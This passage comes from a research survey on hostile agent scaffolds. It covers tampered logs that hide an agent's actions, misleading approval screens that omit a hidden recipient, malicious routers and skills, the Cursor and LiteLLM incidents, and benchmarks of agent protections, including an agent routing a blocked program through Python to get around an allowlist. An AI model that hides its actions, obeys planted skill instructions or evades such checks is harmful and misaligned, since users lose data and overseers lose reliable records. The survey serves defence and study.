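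*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof of why omissions are hard to rule out. Suppose an agent sends two emails with permission and a third without it, but logs only the first two. An honest agent that sent only those two emails would leave an identical log. Any rule based only on the log must give both agents the same verdict, so a rule that is never wrong can't clear either of them.

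A careful reader can still catch some falsehoods. Dai and colleagues changed one detail in each of 115 records and asked models and people to say which records had been altered. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the untouched ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the untouched ones. Three people read each record, and a majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. The researchers had refined the changes until a strong model could not pick out the altered copies even with the originals beside them, so cruder changes would be easier to catch.

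The results also depended on what the researchers asked the model reading the records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 of aider's records that contained an invented sentence when asked whether the record was faithful, but when asked only what had happened, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases. Monitors that look for harmful actions but assume the transcript is accurate may be misled in the same way.

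### The approval screen

A user's approval protects them only if the approval screen describes the action accurately and the same action then runs. A hostile scaffold can show a false description or run a different action after the user approves.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) gives an example of a misleading description. A user asks an agent to email a report to the user's boss. The compromised agent adds a hidden copy to the attacker and leaves it out of an otherwise accurate description of the email. The researchers showed this description to 15 language models acting as automatic approvers, and all 15 approved. The same models all refused when they were then shown a card listing both recipients, which separate, trusted software had built from the actual tool call.

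The models caught 30% of all Kodathala and colleagues' attacks without the trusted card and 98% with it. The card also led them to refuse 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment included no human approvers, so it doesn't show how often people would notice the extra recipient, but neither a person nor a model can object to a recipient that the screen leaves out.

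The second condition can fail even without an attacker. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) reports such a failure in a test of Claude Code. The test assumed that the user had approved one exact command, which saved a set of changes to the project's history. The project also contained a script that added every changed file to that set. In 9 of 20 runs, the saved version included edits to a scratch file that the user hadn't meant to save. The command that ran was identical to the approved one, but it did more than the user expected. Wang planted the script, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary projects.

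A hostile scaffold could show the user one command and run another. It might not have to replace the approval system to do this. Kodathala and colleagues examined how agent software ties an approval to an action, and in four of the eight products where they could measure this, other parts of the software could change the action after approval.

### Limits on the scaffold's control

When a provider runs the model on its own servers, the scaffold can only send requests and handle the replies, so it can't change the model's weights. A user who switches to an honest scaffold gets the same model, though any false memories may carry over. This protection is weaker if the model runs on the user's own computer, where a hostile scaffold might be able to replace the weights file.

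The scaffold also can't alter the provider's logs. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a record the researchers had kept outside the scaffold. But the logs contain only what the provider received and sent back. They don't show which commands ran on the user's machine, and if the scaffold invented the user's request, they contain the invented request.

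The operating system and the network also limit what a hostile scaffold can do. Li and colleagues succeeded in 77% of 1,000 runs overall, but in only 42%, averaged across scaffolds, when the attack needed to keep contact with an outside server. A scaffold without permission to reach the internet can still damage the user's files, but it will have trouble sending them to anyone.

### When a better-aligned model helps

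Alignment here means training a model to act as its developers and users intend. This training affects what the model writes, but it can't stop an attacker from changing the response afterwards. Luo and colleagues write that "the agent executes what it receives", so the agent will act on the altered response however good the original was.

On a benchmark of agent tasks, Luo and colleagues redirected agents in 89.1% of cases by altering the model's responses. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of cases when they put the malicious instructions in the prompt, and in 28.1% when they put them in material that the agent read while working. They caution that these rates aren't directly comparable, since an injection works only if the model follows it, while an altered response doesn't depend on the model's compliance. The results do show that training a model to resist injections doesn't protect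 the agent against altered responses.

The choice of model still made some difference. Altered responses redirected Claude Opus 4.6 in 61.9% of cases and each of the other four models in at least 94%. One possible reason is that many tasks take several turns, so a model may see the effects of an altered action and decline to continue.

Alignment matters more when the scaffold needs the model to carry out the harmful action. Li and colleagues compared two ways of pursuing the same 50 malicious goals in Claude Code. When a hook carried out the harmful action itself, the attack succeeded in 46 cases (92%). When the hook only added malicious text and the model had to act on it, the attack succeeded in 28 (56%). The model's resistance explains only part of this difference, because in 12 of the 50 cases the second kind of hook never started. When it did start, about three-quarters of the attacks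 succeeded. Li and colleagues used only one model for this comparison, and a more resistant one might have stopped more attacks.

An attacker also needs a capable model for difficult tasks. A scaffold can swap in a prepared command without any intelligence at the time of the attack, but breaking into an unfamiliar network requires it. The espionage group that used Claude Code had to lie to Claude about having its targets' permission. If Claude had required evidence, the group would have needed a more convincing lie or a different model. This protection is weaker if an equally capable model will do the work without questions, because the attacker can switch to it. But if the well-aligned model is much more capable than the others, its refusal could prevent the hardest attacks.

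## How often have scaffolds been compromised?

Researchers have mostly measured compromise in the parts that people attach to scaffolds, such as routers and skills, rather than in whole scaffolds. In a test of 428 routers, about 2% altered the agent's commands. In two large surveys of skills, researchers confirmed between 0.1% and 0.2% as malicious. The samples came from particular markets and counted products rather than users, so these figures don't show how likely an ordinary user's agent is to be compromised.

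Hostile code in a scaffold can steal, interfere, or do both. Theft means taking passwords, keys or files, or giving an outsider access to the machine. Malware in a video game could do the same, so this threat isn't specific to agents. Interference means changing what the agent reads or does, for example by swapping a command in the model's reply. This is the distinctive danger of a hostile scaffold, because it can turn an honest model's work against the user. Real attacks have mostly involved theft, while laboratory experiments have concentrated on interference.

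### Routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers, bought through online shops such as the Chinese marketplace Taobao, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley (2026), in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, the team opened an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox, on tasks that called for shell commands, package installs and file changes. They let every returned tool call run and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it replaced a command or package with one that an attacker controlled.

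To detect theft, the researchers planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service in the traffic. Nobody else had a reason to use them, so any later use showed that someone had copied them. The researchers also planted the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only after a trigger | 0 | 2 |
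| Led to use of a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Drained the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

Theft was therefore about twice as common as interference, even in a position that is ideal for interference.

These numbers come from a cheap and informal market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source programs accounted for most of the free ones. The sample did not include routers that companies run for their own staff. Even for the informal market, 28 paid routers are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, the one bad router among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of theft among them is also only weakly reassuring, because a sample of 28 would contain no cases about 30% of the time even if paid routers led to theft as often as free ones.

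The counts may also be too low. One router altered nothing for its first 50 requests, so a short test would have missed it. Another altered only sessions that ran commands without asking for approval and worked on Rust or Go projects, so a test on a Python project would have missed it. The researchers could also see when someone used a credential but not when someone copied it, so they would have missed any theft where the thief was saving the keys for later.

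It can also be hard to tell who is responsible, because routers often forward requests to other routers and the customer chooses only the first. In one of the paper's examples, a request goes through a reseller, an aggregator and a large commercial router before it reaches the company running the model. Some of the routers in the table might be honest businesses that unknowingly sent traffic to a thief.

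Liu, Shou and colleagues also set up insecure relays on 20 domains and 20 internet addresses to see who would use them. Other people's routers began sending traffic through them. The relays eventually carried 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and this traffic exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking for approval, so a hostile relay could have run its own commands on those users' computers. People who buy access through informal relays may be less careful than most, so this percentage probably doesn't describe Codex users in general. But it suggests that the people most exposed to hostile routers have often turned off the approval step that might have stopped an attack.

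In a separate laboratory test, the researchers built a malicious router and sent 1,000 requests for each type of attack through Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw. None of the four checked whether a response matched what the provider had sent. The altered calls arrived in a valid form at least 99.6% of the time. Crosley notes that an approval prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped some of them from running.

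### Three defences against hostile routers

Users can add some protection without the provider's help. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested three ways of doing so on commands their own scripts generated, rather than on traffic from real routers.

The most effective defense was a policy gate, which blocks commands that download from unlisted domains or install unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 altered commands and wrongly blocked 1% of 1,000 harmless ones. But an attacker who knew about the gate could get past it every time by putting the malicious code somewhere the gate already allowed. The perfect score also depended on the choice of attacks, which must all have involved the downloads and installs that the gate checks. A similar list stopped at most 44% of the more varied calls in Fu and colleagues' SIDEL experiments.

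Crosley points out that one section of the paper describes the gate as checking only domains, while another describes it as checking packages too. The difference matters because a router can replace a package with a malicious one with a similar name from the usual registry, and a gate that checked only domains would let it through.

Anomaly screening, which scores how suspicious each tool call looks, did less well. It flagged 89% of altered commands, 50% of swapped packages and 51% of attacks that waited for a trigger, but also 6.7% of harmless calls. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost no swapped packages.

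The third defence was a log of every request and response, kept on the user's side. After an attack, the log can help the user work out which sessions and credentials passed through a bad router, but it can't prevent the attack.

None of these measures stops a router from stealing, because an ordinary router has to read the traffic to forward it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running the router inside hardware that its operator can't inspect.

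### How common are malicious skills?

A skill runs with the permissions of the user who installs it, and the public registries that list skills usually don't review them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026. Pattern-matching rules and a language model flagged 4,287 for suspicious contents. The researchers ran each for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container with fake credentials, and 762 behaved suspiciously. Two researchers then reviewed the logs and code of all 762 and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

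The researchers call this a lower bound. They rechecked 413 of the unconfirmed suspicious skills and found that about 2% were attacks they had missed and 5% were legitimate security tools. The other 93% contained triggers that had not gone off within the 60 seconds. A dormant trigger doesn't prove bad intent, but if all the skills with dormant triggers were malicious, the share of malicious skills would be about 4%, or about 25 times the confirmed figure. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no suspicious pattern.

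One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, reusing one template to imitate a different brand in each. Without that publisher, the confirmed share would have been 0.07%. The January figure is also out of date, because the registries have removed all 157 skills and a later count found 12.6 times as many skills overall.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) reports a similar result from a different method. The researchers used a small language model to find the passages in each skill that it treated most strongly as instructions, then had a larger model judge those passages. They scanned 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, and two of the researchers reviewed 359 that the system had flagged. They confirmed 131 as malicious, classed 80 as hacking tools that don't attack their own user, found 27 false alarms, and couldn't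 agree on the remaining 121. The confirmed malicious skills make up 0.10% of those scanned, or 0.19% if every disputed skill is also malicious.

That count probably misses many skills too. In a laboratory test with the same settings, the system found only 11 of 21 skills containing planted attacks. But 49 of the 131 confirmed skills were undisguised, and some had words like "stealer" in the title. Etteib and colleagues suspect that people uploaded these for testing. The 82 disguised as ordinary tools, 0.06% of the collection, are a better guide to what someone might install by mistake.

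*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of real malicious skills, but the set can't be used to calculate a rate of compromise. Its 703 real malicious skills came from ClawHub, one of the marketplaces that Etteib and colleagues scanned. Of these, 607 (86%) claimed to need another program, which the user or the agent had to install first, and that program was the malware. Two accounts had published 569 of the skills (81%).

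Guo and colleagues built this collection from public reports of malicious skills and then looked for others by the same accounts. It shows which malicious skills people have caught, but not what fraction of all skills are malicious. The search also makes the attacks look more concentrated in a few accounts than they are, because it adds the most skills from prolific accounts.

Two estimates of the rate of malicious skills on the ClawHub marketplace differ twelvefold, so neither should be treated as a general rate. Guo and colleagues cite a count by the security company Snyk, which found 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. Etteib and colleagues confirmed 48 among 30,228, or 0.16%. The two teams looked at different times and used different methods, and the marketplace may have removed many bad skills in between.

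### What the malicious skills did

Most of the malicious skills tried to steal credentials or install malware. Liu, Chen and colleagues classified 110 of theirs as "data thieves", which downloaded and ran outside code but didn't try to override the agent's instructions. Another 16 were "agent hijackers", which tried to override the instructions but didn't download and run outside code. Eight used both techniques, and the remaining 23 used neither.

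Among the skills that interfered, an email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message and not to mention this to the user. Another skill sent all of the agent's requests for Claude to the attacker's server, which acted as a hostile router and substituted a different model. A third used the scaffold's hooks to watch every tool call, send the results to an outside server and copy the agent's memory at the end of each session.

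The seven-to-one ratio of theft skills to hijacking skills is largely due to the publisher with 85 skills, nearly all of which were for theft. Without those skills, 25 to 35 theft skills and 14 to 16 hijacking skills would remain, a ratio of about two to one.

Guo and colleagues found 12 skills (1.7%) that targeted the agent rather than the machine. Leaving out the two most prolific accounts could raise that share to at most 9%. One of the 12 changed the agent's settings so that every later session would fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Guo and colleagues count this as an attack on the agent, though the code it fetched could just as well have stolen files.

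Etteib and colleagues provide the best check on these results because their method looked for malicious instructions. It should have found more interference if interference were common and other scanners were missing it. Of their 82 hidden skills, 35 stole credentials and 34 installed malware, together 84%. Only six mainly tampered with the agent, by switching off its safety controls or planting further instructions, while four spied on conversations and three connected the agent or the machine to an attacker's server.

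This classification sorts cases by the attacker's goal. Sorting by method would give a different answer, because interfering with the agent is rare as a goal but common as a way of stealing. An attacker who uses a skill to make an agent install a fake prerequisite, for example, is changing what the agent does, if only for one step. Liu, Chen and colleagues found 84% of the malicious elements in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5% in program code.

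### The Cursor incident

On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in a marketplace run by Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack to Fireworks, a company that Cursor used to train and run models. Fireworks exposed a key that Cursor had issued to it, and the attacker used the key to copy records of coding agents' past sessions. A few of these records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of the online tools that Cursor's staff used, and found more credentials there, including one that gave access to the cache that supplied extensions to users.

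The attacker therefore reached the scaffold partly through old transcripts. An agent's transcript can contain any password or key the agent came across while working, so a company that keeps transcripts for training is also storing credentials.

The malicious extension was available for about 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to Cursor, as quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). Cursor says at most 5,000 users requested the affected versions. The headline of Cursor's *Security notice*, published the same day, named only version 2.1.313. The later update also listed 2.1.312, so a user who had checked only for 2.1.313 might have wrongly concluded that their machine was clean.

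The security company Phorion examined the extension. Hall (2026) reports in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* that most of it looked like the standard version. The attacker had added code at the start that ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. This code sent information about the machine to the attacker and tried to set up lasting remote access.

The attack failed on Macs with remote login switched off because of a mistake in the code, and Hall found another apparent mistake in the Windows version. The 5,000 users are an upper limit on downloads of the extension, and the attacker could probably control fewer machines than that.

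This was theft by the definition used here. Hall describes no change to the agent's prompts or tool calls, and the same code would have worked as well in an extension unrelated to AI. But anyone who gained remote access to a developer's account could have altered the scaffold later.

### LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source router that many teams run on their own servers. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, the code could access every request and response the affected systems handled.

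Accounts differ on how the attackers got in. Liu, Shou and colleagues attribute the breach to dependency confusion, in which an installer fetches an attacker's package in place of the intended one. Crosley traces it to a stolen token for publishing LiteLLM's releases, which the attackers got through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. A team could guard against dependency confusion by controlling where its installer looks for packages, but this would not help if the malicious release came from LiteLLM's real account.

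Liu, Shou and colleagues treat the incident as an example of large-scale tool-call tampering because the attackers could have rewritten every call. Their account of the danger is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the attackers rewrote any calls, and neither Crosley nor Help Net Security reports an altered one.

Attackers who look for LiteLLM servers have also gone after credentials. *InferD* (2026) describes a honeypot, a decoy that records attacks, set up to imitate a LiteLLM server. It captured two versions of a program meant to collect secrets from services such as Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. The program would have returned the secrets in the reply to the attacker's request, so a monitor watching only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed it. The honeypot recorded the program without running it, so this is evidence of what the attackers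 wanted, not of a successful theft.

### Disclosed flaws

A disclosed flaw shows that an attack was possible, not that anyone carried it out. Crosley lists eleven security advisories for LiteLLM that a public database added on 1 October 2026. The most serious flaw for a router let any logged-in user make LiteLLM send the owner's provider keys to a destination the user chose. LiteLLM's developers began releasing fixes on 9 August. The stolen keys alone would not have let a thief alter other users' traffic.

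A flaw in Cursor's editor could also have allowed interference. According to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-48124*, versions before 3.0.0 could run hook commands from a project's settings file at the end of an agent's turn without asking the user specifically about them. A stranger could put such a file in a shared project, or the agent could create one itself. A sandboxed agent might therefore have written a file that made the editor run commands outside the sandbox.

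### Why theft dominates

The table below sorts the main cases by what the hostile code did, or could have done. Among the cases from earlier sections, the fake copies of Claude Code that Anthropic found collected logins, while the group that secretly replaced Claude with another model both stole and interfered. The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 was only interference.

| Case | Kind of evidence | Theft or interference? |
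|---|---|---|
| 9 of 428 routers put malicious code into tool calls | In the wild | Interference |
| 17 routers led to use of planted credentials, and 1 drained a wallet | In the wild | Theft |
| 157 skills confirmed by Liu, Chen and colleagues | In the wild | Mostly theft |
| 82 hidden skills confirmed by Etteib and colleagues | In the wild | Mostly theft |
| 703 skills collected by Guo and colleagues | In the wild, from public reports | Mostly theft |
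| Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | In the wild | Theft |
| LiteLLM compromise, March 2026 | In the wild | Access to all traffic, with no altered call reported |
| Programs captured by *InferD* | In the wild, against a decoy | Attempted theft |
| LiteLLM flaw that exposed provider keys | Disclosed flaw | Theft possible |
| Cursor flaw that ran hook commands | Disclosed flaw | Both possible |
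| Malicious router built by Liu, Shou and colleagues | Laboratory | Both |

The most likely reason for the pattern is that attackers already have the tools for theft and can sell or use a stolen key right away. Guo and colleagues found a skill whose code for taking over a machine was almost identical to the code in an older malicious Python package, apart from the address it connected to. Interference takes more planning, because the attacker has to want something that the agent in particular can do.

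Part of the gap may also come from how people look for attacks. Using a stolen key sets off an alarm, and malware usually has to contact a server, but a skill that made an agent give slightly biased advice might leave neither sign. In the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a skill reached the final review only if it sent out fake credentials, made unexplained network connections, ran disguised code or tried to gain extra permissions. A skill that only changed what the agent told its user would probably not have reached that review.

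The scanners behind many public reports may have the same blind spot. Guo and colleagues tested VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. It detected 88% of the 703 malicious skills found in the wild, but only 22% of their full set of 3,944, most of which they had generated to cover a wider range of attacks. If security companies use tools like this to find malicious skills, their reports will mostly contain the kinds of malware that such tools already detect.

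This bias could hide a lot of interference, but it probably doesn't reverse the result. Etteib and colleagues searched the instructions themselves and still found mostly theft. The router test also found more theft than interference, even though the researchers ran every tool call that came back and so could detect interference directly.

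## Do the built-in protections of agent software work?

Most agent software comes with protections such as approval prompts, lists of blocked commands and limits on network access. In tests, many of these work well against hostile files, extensions and tool descriptions, though some also block legitimate work and others are easy to bypass. But all these tests assumed an honest core, the part of the scaffold that builds the model's input, reads its output and applies the rules. The results are therefore much less informative about a scaffold that an attacker controls completely than about one the attacker controls in part.

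### Ten mechanisms in 40 scaffolds

HarnessSecurity-Bench is the broadest survey. Zhu and colleagues examined the documentation of 27 open-source and 13 closed-source coding scaffolds, along with the source code where they could get it, and sorted the security features into ten mechanisms. Three language models and two researchers then independently rated all 400 combinations of scaffold and mechanism. Each combination received the majority rating, and researchers decided the 18 cases that had no majority.

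They confirmed 205 implementations, found 83 absent and could not determine the status of 112. Of the 205, 96 are active by default and 109 work only if the user switches them on. One of the ten mechanisms, automatic approval, removes a protection by letting the agent skip confirmations. Excluding it leaves 175 confirmed protections, 92 of them active by default. Someone who installs a scaffold and changes nothing therefore gets, on average, about half of its confirmed protections.

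Audit logging is on by default in 20 of the 22 scaffolds confirmed to have it, while read-only mode is off by default in 30 of 31. Filters for injected instructions are the rarest protection, with only four confirmed implementations.

The unresolved ratings fall mostly on closed-source products, where they make up 53% of all ratings, compared with 16% for open-source products. A closed product may have excellent protections, but outsiders often can't tell. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compares the source code of eleven coding agents and also finds that safety controls range from essentially none to several layers.

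### Switching the protections on and off

Zhu and colleagues then tested nine of the mechanisms, leaving out audit logging because it records actions without stopping them. They used six scaffolds, all running the model GLM-5.2: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot.

Each of the 23 coding tasks combined a legitimate request with planted material that steered the agent towards harm. In one, the user asked for a program that retries failed jobs, and the project's maintenance notes contained the false claim that the agent must empty the job queue for the repair to work. The researchers ran each task ten times with a mechanism on and ten times with it off, wherever the scaffold allowed both, for 2,500 trials in total.

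After each trial, automatic checks tested for specific effects, such as a deleted file or a secret arriving at the attacker's server. Attack success is the share of these checks that found the harm, not the share of trials, because one task can have several checks (the job-queue task had five). Utility is the share of checks passed on the legitimate work.

| Mechanism | What it does | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
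|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | Skips some or all confirmations | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | Blocks all connections, or all except listed domains | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | Prevents lasting changes | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Command allowlist | Lets listed commands run and stops or questions the rest | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
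| Command denylist | Blocks listed dangerous commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| Path restriction | Limits which files the agent can read or change | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| MCP permissions | Limits which outside tools the agent can use | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Project trust | Restricts a project's own settings and instructions until the user trusts it | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
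| Injection filter | Flags or removes planted instructions | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |
| Audit logging | Records actions for later review | Not tested | Not tested |

The mechanisms can't be fairly ranked by these numbers because each was tested on its own tasks and attacks, which is also why the results without protection differ so much. Without protection, the model nearly always fell for the planted material in the allowlist tasks but rarely did in the read-only tasks, where only 10 of 120 checks found harm. Read-only mode therefore had little to prevent.

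The denylist result comes from only one of the two tasks, in which the planted material contained instructions to copy a signing key. The attack success rate on that task fell from 83% to 2.5% across the four scaffolds that allowed both settings. In the other task, the planted material contained instructions to delete a database table, which the agent never did under either setting.

### Approval

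Automatic approval made the biggest difference. When it was off, the reviewer was another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, so the 29.2% isn't an estimate of how well people would do. The figure ranged from zero in Qwen Code to 81.7% in Codex CLI. All six scaffolds had the same reviewer, so the results most likely differed because the scaffolds sent different actions for review.

The reviewer also blocked a lot of legitimate work. In Qwen Code, utility was 50.0% with the reviewer and 94.6% without it. In Claude Code, however, automatic approval did not increase utility, while attack success rose from 43.3% to 100%.

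A human approver might be less strict than the model. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't show that users were wrong to approve them. But people who approve nearly every prompt may stop reading them.

Even a careful approver can struggle if it sees only the command. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so it can remove temporary files in one project and all the source code in another. They tested six existing protection systems on tasks where the harm was inside a tool that the command ran, and harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the system. Their own system, which first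 runs the command in an isolated copy and shows the approver its effects, reduced this to 7.8% and wrongly blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks.

### What the restrictions cost

Network isolation lowered utility by 24.5 percentage points. Of the 162 utility checks lost, 161 involved connections the work required. In one task, the agent had to download packages to repair a project's dependencies, but installing them also triggered planted code that sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the downloads and the data theft. Allowing connections only to the package registry might have saved the task while still preventing the theft, if the attacker's server was somewhere else.

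Read-only mode lowered the score by 34.0 points, mostly because the agent couldn't write the code the user had asked for. It makes more sense for jobs such as reviewing code or answering questions about it.

The command lists did much less harm to utility. The allowlist lowered it by 1.5 points, and the denylist raised it by 5.2 points, partly because copying the signing key had spoiled reports that the user wanted. But the allowlist still let half of the attack checks succeed. In one trial, Qwen Code blocked a malicious program because it wasn't on the list, and the agent then ran the same program through Python, which was allowed. An allowlist that includes a general-purpose programming language permits almost anything, but a coding agent may not be able to do much without one.

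### Averages that hide the differences

The effect of path restriction depends on the scaffold. In the configurations that Zhu and colleagues tested, it cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex CLI and from 90% to zero in gptme, but the rate stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. The overall rate of 46.9% is misleading because it doesn't describe any of these scaffolds. A user who turns on a setting with this name might get complete protection from these attacks or none.

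How well MCP permissions worked depended on the attack. Two of the three tasks pushed the agent towards a privileged operation it didn't need, and permissions cut attack success on these from 83% to 8%. The third gave the agent false records of who had authorised what, so that it would misuse operations it did need, and attack success fell only from 82% to 77%. Removing a tool is an effective protection only when the job doesn't require that tool.

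Project trust had a similar gap. Four scaffolds kept full utility while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%. In one task, however, planted project instructions worked every time on all four, even after the researchers marked the project as untrusted. The fifth scaffold, Gemini CLI, refused to start in an untrusted project, which stopped every attack and every task. That refusal accounts for the whole 20-point loss of utility in the table.

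The injection filter made almost no difference in gptme, the only agent that allowed a comparison with the filter on and off. This filter looks for known patterns and adds warnings, so it would probably miss the planted material, which read like ordinary workflow instructions.

These results probably overstate how well the typical scaffold's protections work. Zhu and colleagues chose six open-source products, each with at most one of the ten mechanisms absent or unresolved, so these scaffolds are unusually well equipped. They also used only one model. A model better at spotting planted instructions would have lowered attack success in both settings and left fewer attacks for the protections to stop.

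### HarnessRisk and the choice of scaffold

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of six models and three general-purpose scaffolds (OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes), without switching individual protections on and off. Its 128 cases cover six stages of an agent's use: configuring it, adding extensions, routine work, storing information, taking consequential actions such as payments, and recovering from an incident. Each case gives the agent a harmless job over three messages and puts a malicious instruction in something the agent reads during the job. The researchers ran every case three times.

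Attack success ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, while utility stayed between 75.0% and 97.6%. An agent that finishes its work may therefore also have done something harmful. On OpenClaw, 59% of all runs completed the user's task and also caused harm or left a lasting change that served the attacker.

The same model can be much safer in one scaffold than in another. Attacks on GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. The scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and handling of stored information, so the comparison doesn't show which feature made the difference. Testing a model on its own can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how safe an agent built on it will be.

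Configuration was the weakest stage on all three scaffolds. In one case, the user asks the agent to set up a searchable index of documents, and a settings file supplied with the task calls for a password in plain text and for sharing the index with the whole workspace. The agent has permission to edit these settings, so a protection that checks only for permission would allow the change.

Agents also often noticed a danger and went ahead anyway. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw identified a specific risk in 97.9% of runs, yet the attack succeeded in 31.2%. For GLM-5.2 on the same scaffold, the figures were 92.2% and 54.7%. In the recovery cases, agents frequently pointed out a compromised password or extension and then left it in place. Overall, combinations of model and scaffold that detected more risks tended to have fewer successful attacks, but a warning in the agent's text doesn't block anything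 unless the scaffold or a person acts on it.

The language model GPT-5.4 scored the runs. Its judgments of attack success matched fixed checks in 89.7% of a sample of 360, so small differences between combinations may be due to scoring errors. Errors at that rate are too few to explain a fourfold difference.

Bai and colleagues let the attacker write files, messages, extensions and recovery records. The attacker can't touch the model, the system prompt, protected data or the platform the agent runs on, and can cause harm only by getting the agent to process hostile content.

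### SafeHarness and added layers

*SafeHarness* tests its own protections, which add four layers to the agent loop. A filter removes suspicious instructions from everything the model reads. When the model requests a tool, a privilege check confirms that the agent may currently use it, and then a safety check scores the request with fixed rules and passes doubtful cases to a second model. A recovery layer regularly saves the state of the work. If the safety check flags an attack, this layer restores the last saved state and temporarily removes the agent's riskier tools.

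The researchers tested three scaffold designs: a simple loop, an agent paired with a critic, and an agent that keeps learned skills in memory. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2 in two modes on 200 tasks from a public safety benchmark with simulated tools. The attacks put malicious text in the request, tool results, tool descriptions or conversation history, or in all four at once.

Averaged over the six combinations of design and mode, the four layers reduced attack success from 52.1% in unprotected agents to 30.4%, a relative reduction of about 42%. They reduced unsafe behaviour by about 38%, also in relative terms. A safety policy in the system prompt, without any of the layers, lowered attack success to 41.2%, so this much simpler measure achieved half of the improvement.

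The attack success figures are hard to interpret because they match the share of attacked tasks on which the agent behaved unsafely for any reason. Agents often behaved unsafely without an attacker, partly because the benchmark includes many requests that a safe agent should refuse. In the simple loop with DeepSeek's standard mode, the rate of unsafe behaviour was 47.7% with no attack and 44.6% with malicious text in the tool results. The layers clearly made the agents safer, but it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from stopping attackers.

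In standard mode, the share of tasks to which the agent with a critic gave a meaningful response fell from 86.5% to 77.9% with the layers. Attacks on the agent with learned skills still succeeded about 54% of the time when the attacker invented earlier conversations in which the user had approved dangerous actions.

*SafeHarness* assumes that attackers cannot change the scaffold's code. An attacker who could would be able to delete all four layers, because they are part of the scaffold. One layer detects altered tool descriptions by comparing each with a signature made when the tool was registered, but the scaffold itself performs the comparison.

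### Partly compromised scaffolds

A scaffold is partly compromised if an attacker controls something it reads or connects to, such as a skill, a tool server or a settings file, while its core still runs the vendor's code. All three studies examine a form of partial compromise. The attacker supplies hostile material, the model may act on it, and the uncompromised core allows or blocks the resulting action.

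For users of such a scaffold who are worried about a malicious skill, the results support switching off automatic approval, blocking the network when the job doesn't need it and removing unnecessary tools. The results also support testing each restriction in the product they actually use, because path restriction worked differently in Codex CLI and Claude Code.

However, these protections mostly check the model's proposed actions, and an extension may be able to act without the model. For example, the scaffold runs hooks automatically, so an allowlist for the model's commands wouldn't necessarily cover a hook's program. A network block on every program the agent starts would be more likely to cover it.

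Partial compromise can also spread. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *When Answering Is Administering* that a service trusted only to answer an agent's permission prompts could change the operator's rules. In HarnessRisk, between 4.0% and 23.9% of runs left a lasting change that served the attacker, for example in the agent's memory, extensions or settings. After such changes, an uncompromised core might enforce rules that the attacker had chosen.

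### Fully compromised scaffolds

An attacker who fully compromises a scaffold controls its core and can disable any protection that the core enforces. Zhu and colleagues recommend that vendors display the security settings actually in force. This would help users catch mistakes in an uncompromised scaffold, but a compromised one could display false settings.

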